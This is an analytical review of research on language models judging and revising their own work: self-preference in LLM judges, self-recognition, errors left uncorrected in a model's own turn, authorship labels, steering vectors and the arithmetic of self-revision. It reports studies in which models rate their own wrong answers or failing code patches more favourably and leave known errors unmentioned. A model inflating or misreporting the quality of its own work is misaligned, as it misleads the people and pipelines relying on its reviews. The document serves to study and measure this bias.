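Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the words of a three-word answer. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. If the last word were more surprising, with a probability of 1/512, the perplexity would be 16. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model because it tends to generate words to which it assigns high probability.

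Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for a link between perplexity and self-preference. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. They first measured the bias of eight judges by comparing them with the human voters:

bias = agreement with voters who preferred the judge's answer − agreement with voters who preferred the other answer.

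GPT-4 had the highest self-preference score. It agreed with people in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%) when they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of 278 (42.5%) when they preferred the other answer, a difference of 0.52.

A fair judge could get a bias score close to GPT-4's 0.52, because people sometimes vote for the worse answer. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 900 of 1,000 pairs and voters are wrong 10% of the time. GPT-4 then receives 820 votes, of which 810 are correct, and its rivals receive 180, of which 90 are correct. A judge that always identified the better answer would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 50% of the votes against it, for a bias of 0.49. An error rate of 10% is realistic, because two such voters would agree 82% of the time, and the human voters in the MT-bench study agreed 81% of the time. The 0.52 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 favoured its own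 answers.

Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity for the judge. Most of the six judges they could test were more likely to choose an answer the lower its perplexity was, and four showed this tendency more strongly than the human voters. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. At a given difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose an answer about as often whether or not they had written it, which suggests that authorship had no additional effect on their choices.

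But the six did not include GPT-4, the judge whose behaviour most needed explaining, because OpenAI did not make the necessary probabilities available. The tests on newer Llama models did include a comparison with human voters, but those models had written none of the answers, so the tests could not examine their preference for their own work.

Perplexity also depends on both style and content. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will assign a higher probability to "Sydney" than to "Canberra", however the sentence is worded. A judge's preference for low perplexity may therefore reflect familiar phrasing, answers that match its own, or both. If it reflects matching answers, the familiarity explanation is close to the correlated-opinions explanation.

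Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on the nine open-weight judges in their study. Familiarity alone would make a judge equally lenient with its own work and with other work it finds equally predictable. But among the quarter of programs most predictable to each judge, the judges were still about 1.5 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed test when the program was their own. Recognition made a larger difference. The ratio was 1.9 for programs the judges identified as their own and 0.7 for those of their programs they did not identify, which they treated more strictly than other models' work.

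This favours recognition over familiarity, at least for code. But it is still a correlation, and a judge that sees nothing wrong with a program may be more willing to claim it as its own, as the results of Davidson and colleagues suggest. On IFEval, the difference between recognised and unrecognised outputs was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

### Changing the words

Panickssery and colleagues suggested a more direct test, rewording a model's text so that the model could no longer recognise it and seeing whether the preference went away. Mahbub and Feng (2025) ran this test in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. They had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, giving a short reason for each answer. The models then judged their own answers against those of other models. Mahbub and Feng focused on cases where the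 judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. In these cases, a judge was much more likely to prefer an answer that it identified as its own, with a correlation of 0.63.

They then had a separate model replace two words in the judge's reason with synonyms, and both recognition and harmful self-preference fell. The table shows the results for four more judges.

| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer | After swapping two words | Recognised its own answers | After swapping two words |
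|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small 24B | 73% | 66% | 8% | 7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71% | 68% | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 72% | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39% | 36% | 46% | 43% |

Human raters saw no difference in quality after the swap across 500 examples, and judges reacted much less to the same changes when neither answer was their own. So the swap did not work by making the answers worse, and something about the exact wording affects how a judge treats its own work.

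The effect is modest, however, and three of these four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The recognition explanation is also hard to reconcile with the results for Mistral-Small, which seldom identified its own answers but preferred them as often as the others did. The experiment also cannot separate recognition from familiarity, because an unexpected synonym makes a text both harder to recognise and less predictable.

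Mahbub and Feng next tried to remove the difference in style altogether. They had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. If style were the main cause, self-preference should have fallen further. Instead, both recognition and harmful self-preference increased. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the style is the same, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with. (A judge may also weaken an argument it disagrees with when it paraphrases it, which would have a similar effect.)

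Mahbub and Feng also tested style against content. The judge wrote a reason for the other model's correct option, and the other model wrote one for the judge's wrong option. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option. Mahbub and Feng take this as evidence that strong models favour their own style even over their own opinion. But a strong model may also write a better argument for the correct option than the other model did, which would make a fair judge more likely to choose it too.

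Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style in a different way and got a different result. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story elements. The models then rated one another's selections without being told which model had made them. Because the sentences were already written, only the choice of items could reveal which model had made a selection, not the wording. A simple classifier identified the right model from these choices 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

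Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 rated its own more than a point higher on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points. Individual judges still varied a good deal, so the near-zero average does not mean that each was neutral.

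Differences between the tasks may explain why, without stylistic differences, self-preference returned in Mahbub and Feng's experiment but disappeared in the one with story elements. Mahbub and Feng used questions with right answers and looked at cases where the judge had already chosen a wrong one. A judge that still rates its wrong answer as correct will prefer it in any wording. It would probably also prefer the same wrong answer from another model, which is the kind of ordinary error that Roytburg and colleagues designed their control to remove. The story elements had no right answer, so a judge could not make this error. Choosing useful elements is also a different task from rating a finished set for originality or coherence, so a model's choices and ratings need not agree.

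### Hiding the author

These results suggest that hiding authorship will help only to the extent that a judge is responding to style. The simplest way to hide authorship is to remove names, but the experiments above already left them out. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, showing judges which model had written each answer reduced self-preference by about 8%, so hiding the names there would not have reduced the bias.

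Rewording a model's output can reduce its self-preference, including in code. Mahbub and Feng had a model rewrite programs in a different style without changing what the programs output. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-4o, it chose the correct one 50% of the time after the rewrite, up from 39%. For the older Llama-3.1-70B, the figure stayed at 37%.

The word swaps can also make a judge less willing to choose its own answer when that answer is right. Six of nine judges became more accurate overall, but DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest, became 2.8 points less accurate. Teams would need to check the effect on overall accuracy before using this method, especially with a strong judge.

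Rewording answers cannot correct a judge's mistaken belief about which one is right. Mahbub and Feng argue that eliminating self-preference completely would mean separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct, which would defeat the purpose of having a judge. They recommend that a model not judge its own answers, or that several judges vote.

### Changing the judge's activations

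Instead of disguising the text, researchers can change the judge's activations while it runs by adding a list of numbers called a steering vector. Ackerman and Panickssery found a steering vector for self-recognition in a small Llama 3 model. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), this vector could make the model claim or deny having written a text, regardless of who wrote it.

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for a vector that would reduce self-preference itself. Llama-3.1-8B, the judge, compared its own summaries of news articles with those of GPT-3.5. Three models from other families also judged which summary was better. When Llama chose its own summary, the choice counted as justified if most of the three agreed and as unjustified otherwise.

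The researchers built one type of vector by averaging the judge's activations over unbiased votes and subtracting the average over biased votes. They built the other by adjusting a vector step by step until it made the judge likely to choose GPT-3.5's summary where the judge's original vote was unjustified. They compared both types with further training on the majority verdicts. The table shows how many votes each method changed when the summaries had no labels. For comparison, it also includes a hypothetical judge that always votes for the other model.

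| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Further training | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Always vote for the other model | 100% | 100% | 0% |

An ideal remedy would change every unjustified vote and leave both kinds of correct vote unchanged. Both vectors changed 97% of the unjustified votes, while a prompt warning the judge about its bias changed none. But the averaged vector also changed 87% of the justified votes, so its effect was close to that of always voting for the other model. The optimised vector changed about half of each kind of correct vote. Further training changed fewer unjustified votes than the vectors did, but also far fewer correct ones.

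Steering also requires access to a model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have. Yang and colleagues had their judges assess one quality at a time, which requires only a different prompt but removed less than a third of the bias on average.

It is also unclear how many of the votes that Barzdukas and colleagues tried to correct were wrong. In one example, Llama's summary led with the announcement of an inquiry into Edinburgh's tram project, while GPT-3.5's led with the trams starting to run after six years of disruption. Llama chose its own summary but switched to GPT-3.5's when the researchers added the vector. They counted this as a correction, although a reader could reasonably prefer either summary. When people checked the majority verdicts used to correct Llama, they agreed with 80% overall but only 44% in the group labelled unjustified, where they sided with Llama's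 original vote more often.

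## The same text judged as one's own and as another's

When a judge prefers its own answer, it may be responding to the answer's quality, wording, conclusion or author. Rewording the answer controls for only some of these factors. Several teams have instead left the text unchanged and varied only who appears to have written it. If a model then treats the text differently, the text itself can't be the reason.

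Researchers can change the apparent author of a text in two ways. The simpler way is to tell the model whose text it is, with a phrase such as "your own selection". The other is to put the text in a particular turn of the conversation. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, in which markers show where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the user, the model or a tool such as a calculator. A researcher can write any text into the model's turn and let the model continue from there, a technique called prefilling.

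Models don't always accept prefilled text as their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone had inserted part of its earlier output. It recognised 9% to 35% of the inserted passages that contradicted its usual preferences, and never misidentified its own text as inserted. Experiments with prefilled text may therefore understate how differently a model treats its own work and others' work.

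### Errors in the model's own turn

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it does not know the right answer, or because it knows the answer but fails to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025; revised 2026) separated these cases by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks a question and the model's turn already contains a wrong answer, which the model can continue. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message must have known enough to correct it.

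Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's turn).

On school mathematics problems with an inserted mistake, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the mistake was in the user's turn and 65.5% of the time when it was in the model's own turn. The blind spot is one minus the ratio of these accuracies, or 1 − 0.655/0.974 = 0.328. A value of zero would mean that the mistake's position made no difference, and a value of one would mean that the model recovered only from mistakes in the user's turn.

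Across 14 open-weight models that don't reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table shows their average accuracy on the three sets of problems. The last column gives their accuracy when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Problems | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A | 91% | 50% | 96% |
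| 1,313 school mathematics problems with an inserted mistake | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| 448 harder mathematics problems with a mistake from a model's real solution | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. But it implies that something needs another look, and every problem in the test contained an error. The test therefore didn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

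Moving the error between the model's turn and a user's message also changes more than its apparent author. A user's message calls for a reply, whereas the model can stop after a complete answer in its own turn. In Tsui's example, the model's turn gives 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, and the model stops there because nobody has asked it to check. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate authorship from position in the conversation, and limits the claim to conversational role.

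### Why "Wait" might help

Tsui's explanation is that developers train chat models on example conversations that mostly contain polished answers, with few corrections. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "however" and "hmm", in several public collections of training examples. The median number per example was zero in five ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections of text written by reasoning models.

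To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. The blind spot fell by 76%, even though fewer than 2% of the examples were about mathematics. On the school mathematics problems, accuracy after an error in the model's turn rose from 2% to 36%. Accuracy after an error in the user's turn fell from 65% to 56%, which accounts for a small part of the drop in the ratio.

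Models that reason at length had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own turn. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B recovered from errors in its own turn 4.5% of the time with reasoning switched off and 89% with it on. The 64.5% average is therefore a poor guide to how today's reasoning models behave.

Training data may not be the whole explanation. Tsui found that the activations of two small models differed consistently depending on whether the same error appeared in the model's turn or the user's. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards the pattern for errors in the user's turn raised its accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 2% to as much as 31%. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

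### Errors the models really made

The inserted errors are useful because the models can usually produce the correct answer, but this also makes these errors different from many of those a model makes on its own. Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers to mathematics and factual questions. When these mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and dataset.

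The 4.3% to 10.8% is the share of their own overlooked errors that the models corrected once the errors seemed to be someone else's. It can't be compared directly with the 64.5% blind spot, because Tsui chose only errors that the models had failed to correct in their own turn. For these errors, the formula would always give a blind spot of 100% if the models corrected any in the user's turn. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch, though some of these problems might also have come out right on any second attempt.

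At least 89% of the overlooked errors remained uncorrected when they were moved to the user's turn. The models may not have known the right answers, since they had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and many of the problems were hard. A stronger model might correct more. But a pipeline has to deal with the errors its generator actually makes, and for these the evidence that a change of position helps is much weaker than one would conclude from the 64.5% figure.

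### Correcting an error without mentioning it

Tsui never asked the models to check their work, so a model may have left an error alone only because nothing prompted it to go back. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) included a request to check the reasoning in every version of their experiment. They inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's reasoning. They repeated it word for word in a user's message, in a calculator's output or in a block marked as memory, or did not repeat it at all. They measured how often the model explicitly identified the statement as wrong.

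In 10 of the 12 model-task combinations, at least one of these positions gave a clear increase, and the largest increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B identified none of the arithmetic errors when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but 87% of them when the memory block repeated them. Each combination had only 30 problems, all chosen because the model had failed to correct the error when it wasn't asked to check.

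Repeating a statement also draws attention to it, so as a control, the researchers repeated it inside the model's own reasoning. For Qwen2.5-72B, this raised the rate by 7 points, compared with 53 for the memory block. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors made it less likely to identify the false statement.

Final answers hardly changed, however. The models often reached the right result without saying that the earlier statement was false. The repeated statement mostly affected whether they reported the error. That still matters in a pipeline where a person or another model later reads the reasoning, because they can carry an unmarked error into the next step.

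In a further test, Chen, Su and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B mathematics problems that it had previously solved. The model adopted a false statement in 83% of cases when the statement came from its own reasoning, but in at most 3.3% of cases when it came from outside. In this test, the statement's position did affect the answer. The main experiment could easily have missed such an effect, because the false statement remained in the model's reasoning in every version.

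Reasoning models again had less room to improve. GPT-oss-20B already identified 77% of the arithmetic errors in its own reasoning. In a small additional test, DeepSeek-R1 identified all the errors, wherever they appeared.

### Rating code it has just written

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model also rates finished work differently when the work appears in its own turn. The model wrote patches (changes to existing code) for problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults and requests, and each project's tests determined whether the patch worked.

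The model then rated how likely the patch was to be correct. In one arrangement, a user's message presented the patch in a fresh context. In another, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In a third, the patch was in the model's previous turn, and the user asked for a rating.

The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Ten working and ten failing patches make 100 pairs of one working and one failing patch, so a judge that rated the working patch higher in 89 pairs and lower in the other 11 would have an AUROC of 0.89.

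In a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the response that contained it, and to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn. Ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working patches, which made the two harder to tell apart. (The paper is inconsistent about which model these figures describe: the text names Claude Sonnet 4, but the caption of the accompanying graph points to GPT-5.)

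When the model rated another model's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patches appeared in its own turn. Position had a large effect only when the model had written the code itself. A developer who tested a judge only on stored examples from other models would therefore miss the problem.

One possible reason is that models react differently to their own text even without a label. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a model's predictions are more certain (lower in entropy) after text it wrote itself than after another model's text. This certainty might make a model readier to accept what it has written, but this is a guess.

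An AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context is compatible with the earlier finding by Pombal and colleagues that GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failed tests, because both the tasks and the measures were different. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. A judge that gives every failing patch a 7 and every working patch a 9 has a perfect AUROC, but a pipeline that accepts anything rated 6 or higher would accept all the failing patches. A good AUROC is useful only if the pipeline also sets a suitable threshold.

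### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Just telling a judge who wrote the text had much less effect. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate how risky a piece of insecure code was. They told each judge that it had written the code, that another model had written it, or nothing about the author. Each judge's average ratings in the three cases were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

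Chae and colleagues found that labels did matter in their study of story elements. As described earlier, average self-preference without labels was close to zero after the adjustments (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06 points). That estimate left out two judges whose scores varied very little, with at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion falling on two neighbouring scores. Including them raised the estimate to 0.18. But when the researchers allowed the effect to differ between judges, they found no clear average self-preference, even with all ten judges included.

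For the part with labels, they formed 40 pairs for each judge, each matching one of the judge's own selections with one by another model that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. Each judge then rated every selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as the work of "another language model". The prompt did not name any model, so a model's reputation could not affect the ratings. The table shows the average scores on the seven-point scale.

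| Who made the selection | Label: the judge's own | Label: another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, whether or not the label was true. Six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, than they gave without labels. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for selections labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for those labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but more when the selection was labelled as another model's.

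If every item carries the same label, a shift like this changes the scores but need not change the ranking. It does more harm when a judge compares work labelled as its own with work labelled as another model's, because the label can then determine which of two closely matched items ranks higher.

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, which are closer to the work of a research pipeline. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and a model outside the group rewrote them all in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The label had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. The lower feasibility scores suggest that the judges did not simply favour anything labelled as their own.

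### Why labels seem to matter in only one study

The two studies of labels conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A seven-point scale spans six points, so 0.43 points is about 7% of the range. The overall effect on research proposals was about 2% of the range. Half a point on a ten-point scale is about 5%, so the code ratings could contain an effect as large as the one found for proposals without it being noticeable. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of labels weak because they compare it with the much larger effect of position, while Chae and colleagues test whether it differs from zero and have 4,800 ratings to detect it.

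Differences between the tasks may explain some of the remaining difference. A security flaw is there to be found whatever the prompt says about the author. A list of story elements has no right score, so a label has more room to influence the rating. In line with this, the label had more effect on originality (0.53 points) than on whether the elements contradicted each other (0.29). But both criteria require opinion, and neither team varied subjectivity while keeping the rest of the task the same. Chae and colleagues also did not test labels on questions with verifiable answers.

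A label also leaves the conversation unchanged, while moving the text to a different position changes the model's context and what the model seems to have just done. The Chae experiments tested labels on single items in a prompt, where the judge had no earlier work to defend or continue. The results are evidence of how a judge responds to a statement of authorship, but they cannot be used to predict how it would rate work it had just produced.

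### Accepting a correction to its own draft

A model that overrates its own work might also resist corrections to it. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using the simple instructions of IFEval. Four mid-sized models wrote drafts, and the benchmark's program identified those that broke an instruction, for example by leaving out a required word. The researchers then found an edit that the program confirmed would fix the fault without breaking any other instruction.

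The model that wrote the draft decided whether to accept the edit while still in the original conversation, where its previous turn contained the draft. A model from another family made the same decision in a fresh context. Neither model was told that a program had verified the edit.

Across 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own writing, and other models rejected 20.4%. The gap was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). A positive gap would have meant that models resist corrections to their own drafts. The estimate is negative, but the interval includes zero.

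The comparison is between different models, which may differ in how readily they accept any edit. The interval alone therefore can't rule out more than a slight resistance, even though its upper end is only 2.7 points. The results for each writer show how much these differences matter.

| Writer of the draft | Drafts | Edits the writer rejected | Edits other models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
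| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |

The models that wrote the drafts all rejected edits at similar rates, while the other models' rates ranged from 9% to 44%. The overall gap is negative largely because strict models judged the drafts by Claude and Llama, and their strictness could hide some resistance by the writers. For GPT-4o mini alone, the interval extends to +14.7 points. Guey and Bougault conclude that they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. A cleaner comparison would show each model its own draft both in the original conversation and in a fresh context.

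In an earlier test with two models and 35 good edits, they labelled each draft with an author instead. The models accepted 44.3% of edits to drafts labelled as their own and 43.5% to drafts labelled as another model's. This also shows no sign of resistance to edits of their own work, but the margin of error is almost ten points.

When the writers rejected a good edit, they nearly always said it was flawed, and only one of 39 rejections expressed a simple preference for the original. Some of these objections may have been justified. For example, one model complained that an edit had added a required name but spoiled a limerick's rhyme, which the program does not check. A model's stated reason also does not prove what caused its decision.

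This null result is compatible with the large effect on code ratings. A model that rates its own patch has to find the fault itself, whereas in this test the researchers had already found it and written the repair. Tyen and colleagues saw a similar difference when they told models where a mistake was. A pipeline whose generator accepts good corrections may still fail if nothing produces them, a problem the experiments on unaided revision address directly.

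### What a fresh context can remove

A fresh context takes the work out of the model's own turn and removes the earlier conversation. If the prompt doesn't mention the author, it removes the authorship label too. The change from 0.89 or 0.92 to 0.99 is good evidence that this helps when a model rates its own code, and it requires only one more call to the model.

The evidence from written reviews is weaker. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 look for planted errors and scored its reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors a review finds with the share of its findings that are real. A review in a fresh context scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session 27.1%, and a second review in that session 21.7%. The fresh-context review's advantage over the second review was statistically clear, but its advantage over the single review could easily be chance.

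The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage over a single review as well. That result came from the first of three runs, in which the fresh context scored 37.2% and the original session 25.7%. In the second run, the original session scored higher. Song later excluded the third run of the single review because there was no way to confirm that its records were the model's real output.

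The comparison is also confounded by language, because the model reviewed the Korean documents in Korean in the original session but in English in a fresh one. Song notes that English might help the model reason, but that the program matching its findings to the Korean list of errors might undercount those written in English. The experiment supports using a fresh context for a second review, but doesn't establish that a fresh context is better for the first.

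A fresh context also doesn't change the model's knowledge or preferences, so a misunderstanding that caused the original error can recur. The judges that favoured their own answers in the earlier studies mostly saw those answers without any history of writing them, so much of their bias would persist in a new session. Tsui's small models failed to correct about nine in ten of their own overlooked errors, even when these appeared in a user's message. A different model may do better with such errors if it doesn't share them.

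In the training experiment example, a fresh critic given the script would not see the generator's reasons for dropping the crashed runs. It could still miss the problem if it also considered dropping crashed runs normal practice.

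## What happens when a model is asked to revise its reasoning

When a model reviews its answer, it may correct a wrong answer or change a right one to a wrong one. The effect on accuracy depends on how often it does each and on how many of its first answers were right.

### The arithmetic of revision

Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Its accuracy after revision is

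a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. It then reviews every answer, correcting 30% of the wrong ones and changing 5% of the right ones to wrong ones. It gains 30 right answers and loses 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%, even though the model is six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

Revision breaks even when the gains equal the losses, or (1 − a)c = ad. Solving for a gives the break-even accuracy:

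a = c / (c + d).

In the example, the break-even accuracy is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. A model with the same two rates would gain from revision if its first-try accuracy were below 86% and lose if it were above. At a first-try accuracy of 90%, c has to be more than nine times d for revision to help.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured how revision affected 29 open-weight models' answers to yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and questions about cause and correlation (Corr2Cause). Two of Meta's Llama models corrected the same share of their errors, but revision had opposite effects on their overall results.

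| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% (381 of 1,089) | 19.1% (44 of 230) | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% (122 of 349) | 5.4% (159 of 2,921) | −1.1 points |

The larger model was much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, but it started with eight times as many right answers as wrong ones. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Just over half of these were on BoolQ, where accuracy fell in 20 of 28 combinations.

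The 17.4% in the first row is suspiciously low. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured 82% for the same model on a sample of the same dataset, so the 25.5-point gain probably reflects a poor first attempt more than skilful revision. Many of the positive results in this field are open to the same doubt.

### The experiments of 2023

Huang and colleagues tested self-correction on datasets where earlier studies had reported large gains. They first asked the model for an answer, then told it to "review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then asked for an improved answer based on those problems. In some runs, they repeated the last two steps. The table gives the percentage of right answers on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

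| Model and dataset | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions | Revision stopped by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The GPT-3.5 results cover more than 1,200 questions per dataset, but the GPT-4 results cover only 200. GPT-4's drop from 95.5% to 89.0% is therefore a net loss of 13 correct answers.

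GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA was probably due in large part to the prompt, which implied that there were problems to find. The wrong options in this dataset are often loosely relevant to the question, so a model prompted to look for problems can easily switch to another plausible answer. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 a more neutral prompt, which said that the answer might be right or wrong. Llama 2 still fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K after two revisions. GPT-4-Turbo lost much less, and with the mildest of three prompts it ended only half a point below its starting score on each dataset, or one question in 200. The experiments are strong evidence that revision didn't help these models, but the harm varied greatly with the model and the prompt's wording.

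The last column shows how earlier studies obtained their gains. Stopping the revision once the answer is right sets d to zero, so accuracy can only rise. It also means that a request to revise signals to the model that its answer is wrong. On CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options, a model could exploit this without any reasoning. If GPT-3.5 had guessed among the options it hadn't yet tried, it would have corrected a quarter of its errors in the first round and a third of the rest in the second. Its accuracy would have risen from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

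Huang and colleagues also showed that a better first prompt can help more than revision. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt lacked a clear instruction to use all of them. When the researchers repeated the original experiment with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of words included from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added the missing instruction to the first prompt, the model included 81.8% of the words at the first attempt. Revision then lowered the figure to 75.1%.

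Huang and colleagues tested a related method, debate, in which several copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. With nine responses per question, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. They did not run the same comparison for a single model revising its own answer, but their figures suggest that voting would have done better there too. GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% after one revision, which took three calls to the model, while a vote among three answers raised a slightly older version's score from 76.7% to 82.5%.

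### What a fair test requires

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the literature up to May 2024 and concluded that no study had reliably shown self-correction by prompting alone on general tasks. They attribute much of the disagreement about self-correction to researchers studying different questions under that name: whether a model can improve its best first answer using only its own abilities, whether it can do so with external information, and whether the final answer is better than other methods would have produced.

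Each question needs its own comparison. To answer the first, the experimenter has to write an initial prompt as good as the revision prompt. Some studies of harmful text asked the model to remove harmful content without first having asked it to avoid such content. If the revision uses external information, the first attempt should have that information too, provided it can use it. A system that searches the web only to check its answer might have done just as well by searching before it answered. This doesn't apply to running code, since the model has to write a program before there is anything to run. The third question requires comparing methods that use the same amount of computation, which many studies did not do.

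In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues also say that studies reporting that self-correction fails should use strong revision prompts, and they note that most work on intrinsic self-correction had used simple ones. The results of Huang and colleagues are therefore good evidence that a generic request to review an answer does not work, but weaker evidence against more elaborate procedures.

Grading can also misrepresent the effect of revision. A program usually has to find the final answer in the model's text, and marks the response wrong if it can't. Suppose a model correctly works out that the answer is 24 but runs out of space before stating it. If the revision states 24, the program counts this as a correction, even though the reasoning hasn't changed. A revision can also run out of space before restating an answer that was originally right, and the program then marks it wrong.

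In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated changes in whether an answer was readable from changes between two readable answers. They tested 29 combinations of model and task, with models of 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. In the 12 combinations where many answers were unreadable, changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes between readable answers did. In some cases, a different set of prompts turned an apparent loss of accuracy into an apparent gain for the same model on the same task. When both answers were readable, revision hardly changed the accuracy of models with at least 4 billion parameters. Smaller models changed their answers more often, frequently for the worse.

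To check that unreadable answers were the cause, Chen, Qu and Wang took the reasoning the models had already written and forced the models to finish it with an answer in a readable format. This removed a median of 71% of the difference between the total effect of revision and the effect among readable answers. The remainder may include some real changes of answer, and a substantial part of the difference remained unexplained in the two combinations with the largest effects.

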